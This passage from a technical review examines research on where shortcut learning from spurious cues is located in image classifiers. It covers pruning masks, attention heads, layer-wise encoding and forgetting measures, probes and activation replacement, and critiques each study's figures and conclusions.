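Le and colleagues conclude that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that classifies using only core features. Their own ablation on CelebA counts against this. Before fine-tuning, the pruned ResNet-18 had a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%, below the original network's 48.5%, so the subnetwork did not already ignore gender. After fine-tuning, it reached 89.6%. Fine-tuning without pruning gave 78.9%, and pruning without the contrastive loss, followed by fine-tuning, gave 41.8%. The choice of weights clearly matters, but it seems to help by preparing the network for further training. If the ISIC network was also fine-tuned, that step may explain part of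 the fall in its s-score.

PruSC does not target a named cue, so it can reduce reliance on several at once. When Le and colleagues grouped the CelebA test images by whether the person had a beard, PruSC raised worst-group accuracy from 42.3% to 89.6%. But when they grouped the images by age, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.2% to 82.0%.

### Deleting the weights for one group

Le and colleagues also tried to find the weights that respond to patches. They froze the ISIC network, left one of the three training groups out of the data, and learned a mask that kept 80% of the network's weights. The deleted weights should include those needed only for the missing group.

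When benign lesions with a patch were left out, the patch made little difference to accuracy. The paper's chart gives 93% for both benign groups, 49% for malignant lesions without a patch and 45% for those with one. Its text gives 99% for both benign groups and about 49% for both malignant ones. In both versions, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, even though these images contain no patch to ignore. Le and colleagues infer that some of the deleted weights carried information about malignancy as well as patches.

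This is reasonable evidence of entanglement. A shift in the class balance can't explain the fall, because leaving out benign images raises the malignant share of the data from 12% to 20%, which should make the network predict "malignant" more often. But removing so many weights may do some damage whatever they encode. Testing a mask of the same size but unrelated to patches would show how much.

Accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 92% to 18% when that group was left out of the data. Le and colleagues take this to mean that the mask deleted a component for benign lesions. But in the remaining data every benign lesion has a patch and no malignant lesion does, so the mask may instead have strengthened the rule "no patch means malignant". That would also explain why accuracy rose from 57% to 87% on malignant lesions without a patch, but not why it rose from 37% to 62% on malignant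 lesions with one, unless the network responds differently to pasted patches and real ones.

### Learning a pruning mask on balanced data

Nahon and colleagues call their pruning method FFW, for "finding fantastic weights". It attaches a gate to each frozen weight $w_i$ and trains only the number $m_i$ that controls the gate. The network then uses

$$\hat w_i=w_i\cdot\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_i\ge 0,\\ 2\,\sigma(m_i/\tau) & \text{if } m_i<0,\end{cases}\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

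All gates start open, so the procedure begins with the original network. The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1 and halves at each stage. A gate with $m_i=-1$ lets through 54% of its weight at $\tau=1$, 24% at $\tau=1/2$ and less than 0.1% at $\tau=1/8$, so lowering the temperature gradually deletes the weights behind partly closed gates. A second version of the method puts the gates on whole channels.

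An auxiliary classifier of the same size as the last layer learns to predict the cue from the penultimate layer's outputs. Its own training does not alter the network or the gates. The gates then minimise

$$J=L(y,\hat y)+\gamma\, I(b,\hat b),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, $b$ is the cue, $\hat b$ is the auxiliary classifier's prediction of it, and $\gamma$ was 10 in the main experiments. The mutual information $I$ measures how much $\hat b$ reveals about $b$. With ten equally common colours, it is log 10, or about 2.3, if the auxiliary classifier is always right, and zero if it can only guess. Maximising the auxiliary classifier's error would not do the same job. A classifier that called every man a woman and every woman a man would have 0% accuracy and still reveal everyone's gender.

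FFW needs cue labels and a balanced dataset. With both, it raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3% on BiasedMNIST with a 99.5% correlation between colour and digit. The auxiliary classifier's accuracy at predicting colour fell from 99.8% to 17.1%, where chance is 10%. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 87.1%, and the auxiliary classifier predicted gender no better than chance.

The FFW mask evidently relies on core features that ordinary training has already produced, rather than building a new digit classifier. This needed testing because choosing among half a million weights with balanced data is arguably itself a form of training. Nahon and colleagues applied FFW to BiasedMNIST networks at different points in training, with a 99% correlation. After half an epoch, the best subnetwork it found had an accuracy of 10%, which is chance. After ten epochs, the full network scored 16.7% and the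 subnetwork 46.4%, and after complete training they scored 88.5% and 97.8%. When the correlation was 99.9%, the fully trained network scored 10.0% and FFW reached only 22.3% even with balanced data, so few usable core features can have been there.

### Learning a pruning mask on biased data

FFW does harm without balanced data, which are often unavailable. On BiasedMNIST at a 99% correlation, learning the mask on the biased training set lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 80.6%. De Moura Matos and colleagues designed BISE (bias-invariant subnetwork extraction) for cases without balanced data, but it still needs a cue label for each training image.

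BISE works on channels and other whole units, which gives a ResNet-18 only 3,840 gates for its 11.2 million weights. A gate is fully open if $m_i\ge0$ and fully closed otherwise. Such a step has no slope that could guide training, so the method computes outputs with the hard gate but updates $m_i$ as if the gate were the smooth curve $\sigma(m_i/\tau)$. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Attach an auxiliary classifier to the frozen network and train it for 50 epochs to predict the cue.
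2. For ten epochs, update both the gates and the auxiliary classifier on each batch.
3. Halve the temperature, train the auxiliary classifier for another 50 epochs, and return to step 2. Stop when the temperature is below 0.001, which takes ten rounds.

BISE reweights the classification loss to correct for the biased data. With $C$ classes and a correlation of $\rho$, each majority image gets the weight $\frac{1}{C\rho}$ and each minority image gets $\frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$. For ten classes and a 99% correlation, the weights are 0.10 and 90. Minority images then make up 90% of the total weight, as they would if the cue were random. BISE computes the mutual information on minority images alone, because the cue always matches the label on majority images.

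On CelebA, BISE raised accuracy from 76.5% to 89.7% while removing 68% of the parameters. Fine-tuning the remaining weights on the reweighted data raised it to 91.8%. Results on Corrupted-CIFAR10 depended on the strength of the correlation. The last column of the table gives results for the channel version of FFW, which Nahon and colleagues applied to similar networks whose original accuracy was 1.5 to 4 points lower.

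| Correlation | Standard training | BISE | BISE with fine-tuning | FFW on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 61.0% |
| 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% | 57.9% |
| 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% | 52.0% |

At 99% correlation, BISE alone made the network slightly worse on average, and its three runs had a standard deviation of 11 points. De Moura Matos and colleagues say that the method can succeed only if the network contains an unbiased subnetwork. The FFW results suggest that it did contain a much better one and that BISE failed to find it. A likely reason is that only about 500 training images break the correlation, and the network has already trained on them for 200 epochs. If it has memorised them, they have little loss left, and even a weight of 90 gives the gates little guidance. Refitting the last layer on images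 that the extractor has already seen has the same problem.

How BISE works is also less clear than its design suggests. On BiasedMNIST at a 99% correlation, accuracy after pruning was 96.1% with the full method, 96.0% without the mutual information term, and 91.1% without the reweighting. The mutual information term, which targets the cue, therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, although it led to slightly more pruning. A new auxiliary classifier, trained on balanced data, could still identify the colour for 82.1% of images after pruning, compared with 97.6% before, so the subnetwork retained colour information even though it relied on it much less. FFW's lower figure of 17.1% comes from the classifier that its gates were trained against, so a new classifier might recover more.

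The gain still depends on choosing the right channels. Deleting channels at random, or those with the smallest weights, never improved on the original network. Choosing the right ones doesn't require perfect cue labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a second network on CelebA for one epoch and used its predictions in place of the labels, because they assumed that a network learns the cue first. BISE then reached 87.5%, or 85.1% without using validation data to pick the best mask.

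### Neurons and attention heads in transformers

Separable neurons are harder to find in vision transformers. In the ViT-B/16 that Le and colleagues trained, the mean s-score was 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and no clear set of neurons focused on the cue alone. Yet DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76% on ISIC and from 66% to 86% on Waterbirds. The mean s-scores afterward were 0.26 and 0.14, so DFR again left the neurons' focus on the cue about the same. A linear classifier can separate two features that are spread over many neurons if they lie in different directions.

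Le and colleagues attribute the low scores to heatmaps that spread over the whole picture, since attention lets every token draw on all the others. This may be right for ISIC, where patches are fairly small, but it fits Waterbirds badly. The background usually fills most of a Waterbirds picture, so a diffuse heatmap should score high. The transformer's heatmaps must either have concentrated on the bird or often have been empty, which counts as zero.

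Each transformer layer also contains units larger than neurons, called attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. In an ISIC example from Le and colleagues, four heads in one layer strongly connected a token on the lesion to the calibration patch. They take this as a sign that the transformer encodes the lesion and the patch together, though attention weights alone do not show what a head passes on or whether the prediction uses it.

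The strongest case for separable heads comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which can classify a picture by comparing it with a phrase for each class. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) splits CLIP's representation of an image into a sum of contributions from its heads and finds phrases that describe each contribution. Some heads specialise in colour, shape or place. The researchers hand-picked the heads for place and replaced their contributions with the average over many images. For the ViT-L version, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.7% to 72.9%. The method needed no training or cue labels, but someone had to know that the background was the cue.

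Deleting ten random heads raised the same figure to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so part of the gain may not be specific to the heads for place. The gain was smaller in the ViT-B version (from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% after random deletion) and the ViT-H version (from 37.2% to 43.3%). Many heads had no clear role. CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so these results concern a background feature that it learned from general photographs and captions.

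*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) applies a similar procedure to several transformers and reports the effect on all four Waterbirds groups. In CLIP, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.6% on waterbirds on land but fell from 92.0% to 81.4% on waterbirds on water. In DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.5% on the first group and fell from 98.5% to 97.1% on the second. Some loss on majority groups is expected when a helpful cue is removed, so it does not prove that the deleted components also carried core features.

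*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the heads automatically. It compares the heads that matter most when CLIP misclassifies minority images with those that matter most when CLIP classifies them correctly. The method treats heads that are more prominent in the errors as spurious and replaces each one's output with its average. This requires cue labels or CLIP's own predictions of them. Yeo and colleagues also observed a separate representation of the association between the class and the cue, which a division into core and spurious units leaves out.

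An attention head can attend to a cue without noticeably affecting the prediction. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a head in ViT-B/16 that concentrated on text in the corner of 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted out the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and hardly changed in the others. Deleting the head from a version trained to diagnose X-rays changed 4.9% of predictions where the head had focused on the text and 5.2% where it had not. Also deleting two other heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

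Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information about the text. However, they chose the two additional heads because the heads' attention was narrowly focused, which doesn't establish that those heads process the text. The results would also fit a classifier that doesn't use the text. Comparing its diagnoses before and after painting out the text would distinguish the two explanations.

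## The view that shortcuts are spread across the whole network

Deleting units repairs a network only if some of them carry the cue and little else. But a shortcut may depend on many layers that adapted to one another while training on the same biased data. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, argue that it usually does. They measure how much of the error caused by the shortcut goes away when part of the network trains on data without the spurious correlation, rather than where the cue is readable.

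### Splitting the error between the extractor and the last layer

Suppose two copies of a network start from the same weights. One trains on clean data, where the cue carries no information about the label, and the other on skewed data, where the cue almost always matches the label. The second copy makes more errors on clean test images, and the difference between the two copies' error rates is the error due to the shortcut.

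To divide the gap between the feature extractor and the last layer, Tsoy and Konstantinov also train two hybrids. Let $E_{cs}$ be the error of a clean extractor whose last layer trained on skewed data, $E_{sc}$ the error of the opposite hybrid, and $E_{cc}$ and $E_{ss}$ the errors of the unmixed networks, all on clean test images. The gap can then be split in two ways:

$$E_{ss}-E_{cc}=(E_{ss}-E_{cs})+(E_{cs}-E_{cc}),$$
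$$E_{ss}-E_{cc}=(E_{ss}-E_{sc})+(E_{sc}-E_{cc}).$$

In the first line, $E_{ss}-E_{cs}$ is the extractor's spurious feature encoding. Both last layers trained on skewed data, so the difference comes from the extractors. The remaining term, $E_{cs}-E_{cc}$, is core feature underutilisation, the error added by training the last layer on skewed data even when the extractor is clean. In the second line, $E_{ss}-E_{sc}$ is the last layer's spurious feature amplification, the error removed by training that layer on clean data instead. The remaining term, $E_{sc}-E_{cc}$, is the extractor's core feature forgetting.

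A ResNet-18 that classified photographs with a watermark as the spurious cue had an error of 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training, a gap of 21 points. Combining the clean extractor with a skew-trained last layer gave an error of about 4.3%, so in this split, encoding by the extractor accounts for all 21 points. Combining the skew-trained extractor with a clean last layer gave an error of about 9.3%, so in this split, amplification accounts for 16 points and forgetting for 5.

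Tsoy and Konstantinov measure only errors, so the names of the four terms are interpretations. A clean extractor might lower the error by supplying less of the cue or more of the core feature, and the encoding term includes both effects.

### Training the clean and altered networks together

The simplest way to make a hybrid would be to finish training one network, freeze part of it and retrain the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid this because layers that adapt to finished neighbours may learn differently from layers that develop alongside them. Instead, they train an anchor network and an altered network in parallel. To alter selected blocks of a clean network, the procedure is:

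1. Start both networks from the same weights.
2. Draw a batch of clean images and make a skewed version of it.
3. Update the altered network on the skewed batch and the anchor on the clean batch.
4. Copy the anchor's weights into the altered network for all blocks except the selected ones, then return to step 2.

The selected blocks therefore train only on skewed data, but at every step they adjust to neighbouring blocks that train only on clean data. Swapping the two kinds of data gives a skewed anchor with some blocks that trained on clean data.

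The same definitions apply to any set of blocks. A set's encoding is how much the skewed network's error falls when the set comes from the clean network and the other blocks train around it on skewed data. Its forgetting is how much the clean network's error rises when the set comes from the skewed network and the other blocks train on clean data. Dividing either figure by the whole gap in error between the two networks gives a share that is comparable across datasets.

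Tsoy and Konstantinov made a clean version and a fully skewed version of three datasets. For CIFAR-10, they blended a handwritten digit into the upper-left corner of each photograph, at either three quarters or one quarter strength. The digit is random in the clean version and matches the class number in the skewed version. For Waterbirds, they chose backgrounds at random in the clean version and by class in the skewed version. For CelebA's hair-colour task, they balanced the groups in the clean version, then made the skewed version by replacing blond men with blond women and dark-haired women with dark-haired men. Because the replacements are different people, the clean and skewed portraits differ in more than gender.

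In the skewed training sets, either 127/128 of the images ("common") or 15/16 ("rare") come from the fully skewed version. The remaining images have random digits, which sometimes match the class, so the correlations on CIFAR-10 are about 99.3% and 94.4%. Even the rare skew is about as strong as the usual correlation in Waterbirds.

Clean images still contain the cue. A network trained on random watermarks can learn to ignore them, whereas one that has never seen a watermark might respond to them more. The results for "clean" layers therefore apply to layers trained on many counterexamples.

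The four architectures are VGG-11, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and the small vision transformer DeiT-Ti. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each into six blocks, from the initial convolution (block 0) to the final linear classifier (block 5). In ResNet-18, blocks 1 to 4 are the four stages, and in DeiT-Ti each of these blocks contains three of the twelve transformer layers. They ran each experiment five times. Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with the common skew, the strong watermark and the AdamW optimiser.

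### Changing one block at a time

If the shortcut sat in a single block, that block should account for nearly the whole gap. The table gives each block's shares for ResNet-18 on the watermarked photographs.

| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2.4% | 9.8% | 16.9% | 46.1% | 66.0% | 2.7% | 143.9% |
| Forgetting | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 0.3% | 10.7% |

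No block accounts for the whole gap. The sums also show that the blocks' contributions aren't additive. In a network with two blocks whose shortcut works only if both have trained on skewed data, making either block clean would remove the whole error, so each would have an encoding share of 100% and the sum would be 200%. Making only one block skewed would cause no error, so each would have a forgetting share of 0%. The ResNet-18 results resemble this case. A clean block 4 prevents two thirds of the error even though the other five blocks train on skewed data, while a skewed block 4 does little damage when the other five can adjust to it using clean data.

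The interaction differs on CelebA, where the encoding shares for ResNet-18 sum to about zero. A single clean block hardly weakens the gender shortcut, presumably because the skew-trained blocks around it adapt until enough information about gender gets through. Making only block 4 clean prevents just 12% of the error, but making it clean when blocks 0 to 3 are already clean prevents another 64.5%.

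In VGG-11 on CelebA, combining a clean block 4 with five skew-trained blocks even raised the error, from 21.3% to 32.5%, an encoding share of −73%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that block 4 was poorly suited to carrying the cue, so the blocks around it mixed the cue with core features and corrupted those features. The altered network still used gender, since its error on fully skewed portraits was only 0.5%.

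### Changing blocks from the input onward

To account for interactions between blocks, Tsoy and Konstantinov also altered the first block, then the first two, and so on. They report how much each additional block increases the encoding or forgetting share. The table shows these shares converted back into approximate error rates for the watermarked photographs. It also lists the errors they measured on fully skewed images.

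| Blocks from the anchor | Clean anchor, rest skew-trained: clean test | Same networks: fully skewed test | Skewed anchor, rest clean-trained: clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 0 | 24.8% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 0–1 | 22.6% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 0–2 | 17.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| 0–3 | 7.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 0–4 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 9.3% |
| All | 4.3% | 4.2% | 25.3% |

If only the last layer trains on clean data, the error falls from 25.3% to about 9.3%. This closes 16 points of the 21-point gap, so the last layer accounts for 76% of forgetting. The result fits the success of DFR, although the last layer here had a full clean training set, while DFR uses a few hundred balanced images.

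Yet the last layer does not create the shortcut by itself. When a last layer was trained on skewed data on top of a clean extractor, its error on fully skewed images was 4.2%, the same as the clean network's. With access to the watermark, it should have come close to the skewed network's 0.3%, so the clean extractor left it almost no shortcut to learn. The layers that cause a shortcut can therefore differ from the best ones to repair. Here the shortcut arose only when the extractor was trained on skewed data, but retraining the last layer, with its few thousand weights, removed three quarters of the resulting error.

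The middle column also shows where the clean network discards the watermark. With blocks 0 to 3 clean, skew-trained later blocks reached an error of 1.3% on fully skewed images, lower than the clean network's, so they must have received information about the digit from block 3. When block 4 was also clean, the advantage disappeared. A network can carry a cue through most of its layers and still make predictions that hardly depend on it.

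Training both block 4 and the last layer on clean data would lower the error to about 5.3%, but this is a much larger repair because block 4 contains about three quarters of a ResNet-18's weights.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that networks first encode the cue and then forget core features in later layers. The results support this less well than they seem to, because altering the blocks in order from the input would produce this pattern even if every block played the same part. In the imaginary network with two interchangeable blocks, making the first clean removes the whole error, so the first is credited with all of the encoding. Making the first skewed does no damage until the second is skewed too, so the second is credited with all of the forgetting.

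The last layer's share of forgetting is particularly odd because no later layer depends on it for core features. This share is the error that disappears when only the last layer trains on clean data, which is exactly how Tsoy and Konstantinov define that layer's amplification of the cue. It was also just 0.3% when the last layer was the only skewed block.

A safer reading is that the encoding shares indicate how early clean training must begin to prevent the shortcut, and the forgetting shares indicate how late it can begin and still repair the damage. Altering the blocks from the output backward would show how much of the pattern is due to the order in which they are altered.

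### Repairs that reach beyond the last layer

In the worked case, about 5 points of error remain when only the last layer is trained on clean data. If the extractor loses core features before its output, the all-layer classifier of Hameed and colleagues should recover some of them. They compared it on ResNet-50s with last-layer retraining and with retraining only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. The table gives worst-group accuracy. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion photographs.

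| What trains on balanced data | CelebA | Waterbirds | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 86.0% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Classifier on features from all layers | 88.6% | 90.9% | 69.7% |
| Scales and shifts of normalisation layers | 85.5% | 89.0% | 53.6% |

Using all layers helped on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. The 2.4-point gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. Even with all layers available, most of the selected features came from late layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured the extractor's share of ResNet-18's forgetting at 33% on Waterbirds and about 20% on CelebA, which would suggest a larger benefit on Waterbirds. The results show the opposite pattern, so they don't support the forgetting measure, though the comparison is loose because the networks and training differ.

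The normalisation result on CelebA is more informative. Changing only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers throughout the network did nearly as well as refitting the last layer. This is another reason not to infer a shortcut's origin from a successful repair. The experiment changed all the normalisation layers together, so it does not show that the early ones matter more.

### Do shallow layers encode the cue?

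Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features. This is true in the sense that these layers have larger shares of encoding than of forgetting, but it doesn't mean that most encoding happens in them. In the fine-tuned networks, the first convolution contributed at most 7.2% of it, and the first three blocks together contributed less than half in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture.

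| Encoding share of blocks 0–2 | Watermarks | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

For each architecture, the first half of the network contributed more on watermarks than on CelebA. On CelebA, block 4 had the largest share in all four networks, between 59% and 65%. A later location for the gender cue is plausible because gender in a portrait depends on many parts of the face and hair, while a digit in a fixed corner is a simple pattern.

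The transformer encoded the cues earlier than the convolutional networks, possibly because attention in the first layer can carry information from the corner to any other part of the picture. Wang and Lu likewise find that after early layers capture a local cue, it spreads across later representations.

The cue may be readable in early blocks even though their shares are small. The method compares clean and skewed training from the same ImageNet weights, so anything the two networks still have in common cancels out. If the first convolution already responded to the strokes of a digit before fine-tuning, and neither network changed it, its encoding share would be zero. The small shares are evidence only against the claim that training created the shortcut in the first layer.

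### Training from random weights

Shortcuts did more damage without pretrained weights. VGG-11's error on watermarked photographs rose from 7.0% after clean training to 57.5% after skewed training. The first block of the transformer also became much more important. Its encoding share was 24% for the strong watermark, 75% for the weak one and 20% for gender in CelebA. The 75% reflects a small effect, because the whole gap in that case was under 7 points.

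The convolutional networks changed differently, encoding watermarks in later layers than they did after fine-tuning, but the Waterbirds background in earlier ones. In VGG-11, block 4's contribution to encoding watermarks rose from 9% to 52%, and the first three blocks' contribution to encoding the background rose from 33% to 56%. Starting weights therefore affect where a network encodes a shortcut, and their effect depends on the cue and the architecture.

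Tsoy and Konstantinov also write that forgetting moves to later layers when networks train from scratch, but their results with AdamW and the common skew mostly show the opposite. In ResNet-18, the last two blocks' share of forgetting fell from 96% to 77% on Waterbirds and from 95% to 91% on strong watermarks, and barely changed on CelebA.

The single-block results differ even more from those for fine-tuned networks. For ResNet-18 on watermarks, the encoding shares sum to −22% instead of 144%, and the forgetting shares to 67% instead of 11%. One reason may be that the altered networks were hard to train. Of 2,640 single-block experiments from scratch, 227 diverged, compared with 7 of 3,840 altered networks in fine-tuning. Tsoy and Konstantinov excluded these runs, but the remaining runs may still reflect the difficulty of training around a block that follows a different network, as well as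 the effect of the shortcut.

### Dataset, architecture and optimiser

To find out what determines the location, Tsoy and Konstantinov calculated how much of the variation in the blocks' shares each factor explains.

| Variation explained | Dataset | Skew frequency | Architecture | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, fine-tuned | 45.7% | 0.4% | 26.3% | 3.3% |
| Forgetting, fine-tuned | 14.7% | 21.0% | 9.1% | 33.5% |
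| Encoding, from scratch | 40.7% | 0.4% | 23.1% | 0.6% |
| Forgetting, from scratch | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.7% | 2.1% |

The paper gives two different sets of totals for the fine-tuned networks. In the introduction, dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% of the variation in encoding, and skew frequency and optimiser explain 62.3% of the variation in forgetting. In the results section, the figures are 83.8% and 57.0%. The single factors in the table add up to only 72.0% and 54.5%, so the totals presumably include interactions between factors. All three sets of figures support the same ranking.

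In the fine-tuned transformer on strong watermarks, the last layer's share of forgetting was 80.6% with AdamW and 84.5% with SGD when the skew was common, and 63.7% and 71.6% when it was rare. Forgetting was thus more concentrated in the last layer when the correlation was stronger and when the optimiser was SGD. But each optimiser had its own learning rate and weight decay, which may explain the difference between them better than the update rule does. In networks trained from scratch, the optimiser accounted for almost none of the variation in forgetting, while dataset and architecture together accounted for 51.8%.

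A cue's effect on deeper layers also depends on how the cue is distributed over the training images. In an earlier experiment with patch-like cues and convolutional networks, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, found that this effect was greater when a cue was present in every image of a class than when it was present in only some. The effect was also greater when a cue affected a single class than when it affected several.

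### Predicting the effect of changes to single layers

If the measures are useful, they should predict which blocks are worth changing. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this on three of the architectures. They retrained the networks on skewed data while tripling the learning rate of one block or two neighbouring blocks, or cutting it to a third. In other runs they multiplied or divided the weight decay by ten. They also froze every block except one after a short period of ordinary fine-tuning. For each type of change, they fitted an equation that uses the blocks' encoding and forgetting shares to predict what share of the gap the change closes, with separate terms for the first and last layers.

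The two shares helped to predict the effects of changing the learning rate and of freezing blocks, but not of changing weight decay. The whole equation explained 54% of the variation in the effect of lowering the learning rate, 36% for raising it and 32% for freezing blocks, but at most 7% for changing weight decay. In blocks with much encoding, lowering the learning rate tended to help and raising it tended to make the shortcut worse.

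However, the predicted benefits are small. For block 3 of ResNet-18 on watermarks, which has 46% of the encoding, the coefficients imply that cutting the learning rate to a third would close about 4% of the gap, or less than 1 point of error. Tripling it would widen the gap by about 12%. The last layer's large forgetting share predicts a benefit from a higher learning rate, but the separate term for that layer cancels nearly all of it.

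The data also come from only nine combinations of dataset and architecture, and Tsoy and Konstantinov fitted and evaluated the equations on the same results. Predicting the effects in a new dataset or network would be a stronger test. They conclude that researchers using methods such as surgical fine-tuning need to choose the layers for each dataset and architecture. The large differences in encoding support this conclusion even without the equations.

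### Local and diffuse cues in medical images

Work on medical images gives some independent evidence that a shortcut's depth in the network depends on the type of cue. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained ResNet-18s to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They added either faint noise across the whole image or a small square, each perfectly correlated with the disease. After training, they attached a linear classifier to each intermediate layer and measured its confidence by how far its predicted probability was from 0.5.

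When the cue was noise, confidence in the earliest layers was far higher than in a network trained on unaltered images. When the cue was a square, confidence was much higher only in later layers. This is consistent with the idea that early filters can detect diffuse patterns directly. But confidence measures what can be read from each layer, not what the network's prediction depends on.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for the same pattern with real cues. They attached 17 linear classifiers to the frozen ResNet-50 of MedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with reports. One cue was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The classifiers' confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the network's 16 building blocks, then rose sharply for patients with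 a collapsed lung, whether or not they had a drain. Most of the increase may therefore reflect the disease rather than the cue.

A second dataset showed an earlier rise that could reflect noise patterns from different scanners. The evidence is very weak, because one scanner had only four positive test images and its images also had a letter "R" in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues say they cannot tell from their curves whether that cue is local or diffuse. They also inspected five images labeled "no drain" and found drains in three.

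Boland and colleagues' repair method tests the role of intermediate layers more directly. A teacher network first trains on a small set of images without the cue. A student network then trains on the biased images while matching the teacher's predictions, either at the final output alone or also at intermediate layers. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the network detects, and the table shows the gap in sensitivity between images that follow the correlation and images that break it.

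| Training on chest X-rays | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 points | 100 points | 99 points |
| Matching the final output only | 83 points | 66 points | 42 points |
| Matching 17 intermediate layers as well | 27 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| Standard, on images without the cue | 13 points | 2 points | 2 points |

Guidance at the output left most of the bias for noise and fixed squares, while guidance inside the network removed most of it for all three cues. Matching only five intermediate layers worked about as well as matching 17, but Boland and colleagues drew the five at random in every epoch, so the result doesn't identify which layers matter. The weaker results from output guidance don't count against last-layer retraining, because the student that matched only the final output still trained all its layers, including the last,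 on biased images.

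## Whether a cue found in a layer drives the prediction

A cue can be detectable in most of a network's layers yet barely affect its predictions, as was the case for watermarks in Tsoy and Konstantinov's clean ResNet-18. A cue can also keep affecting the prediction after it is no longer detectable in the part of the image where it appeared. Classifiers attached to single layers can't reveal either case, so researchers also change a layer's outputs and rerun the rest of the network to see whether the prediction changes.

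### What a linear probe can prove

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the output of a frozen layer. If it can predict a feature in new images, the layer contains information that correlates with that feature. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used linear probes with synthetic images, where they could control how well each feature predicted the label. When two features both predicted it, the networks came to favour one, and which one they favoured reflected how easily a probe could decode each feature before training. In ResNet-50s, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture. Training strengthened the features that the task needed but only partly suppressed the others.

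Both findings limit what a probe can show about whether a cue drives the prediction. A probe can detect features that exist even without training. Because training only partly removes unneeded features, a probe can also detect features that don't affect the prediction. For example, it can detect shape in the hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers that classify by texture.

A probe may succeed without detecting the cue. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe for water that actually detected waterbirds would be right on 95% of the images. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object that tests of one concept at a time flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other, and that the tests' scores are not comparable across layers. Training and testing the water probe on images in which birds and backgrounds occur independently would prevent it from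 using the bird to predict the water.

The classifier can also rely on a different direction from the one the probe finds. Vitry and colleagues search frozen vision models for spurious directions that affect decisions, and these need not match the annotated ones. Deleting the probe's direction could then leave the shortcut intact.

### Ablation and activation replacement

Ablation sets some units to a fixed value, usually zero, and measures how the prediction changes. A change proves that the prediction depends on those units, but not that it depends on the cue. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 when the picture contains water and 5 when it doesn't, and the last layer multiplies this by 3. Setting the neuron to zero lowers the score by 18, but only 3 of those points come from the water. Activation replacement instead inserts the neuron's value from a copy of the picture without water, which lowers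 the score by 3, the water's contribution. However, someone has to make the copy, and any other difference between the two pictures counts as an effect of the cue.

Neither method proves much when the prediction stays the same, because other neurons may carry the same information.

*Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, 2026) combined tracing with intervention. The study used automated concept discovery to find the visual patterns behind a shortcut in one network, then looked for them in another network trained without the biased data. The second network still distinguished these patterns, so a network can represent the cue without learning the shortcut. The patterns could be traced through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools features across positions. Deliberately weakening them changed how much the prediction relied on them,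 which is evidence of reliance that tracing alone can't provide.

### Following a cue through the layers

Wang and Lu apply activation replacement at each layer to find how deep into the network the cue's original position in the image still controls the prediction. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for image $x$, and $z_c$ the score for that class. They keep an image only if removing the cue, which gives the copy $x'$, lowers $z_c$ by at least 0.5. About half of the suitable images pass, so the results describe only images on which the cue has a clear effect.

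Let $h_l(u)$ and $h'_l(u)$ be the activations of layer $l$ at position $u$ for the image and the copy, and let $M_l(u)$ be 1 where the cue lies and 0 elsewhere. The replacement gives

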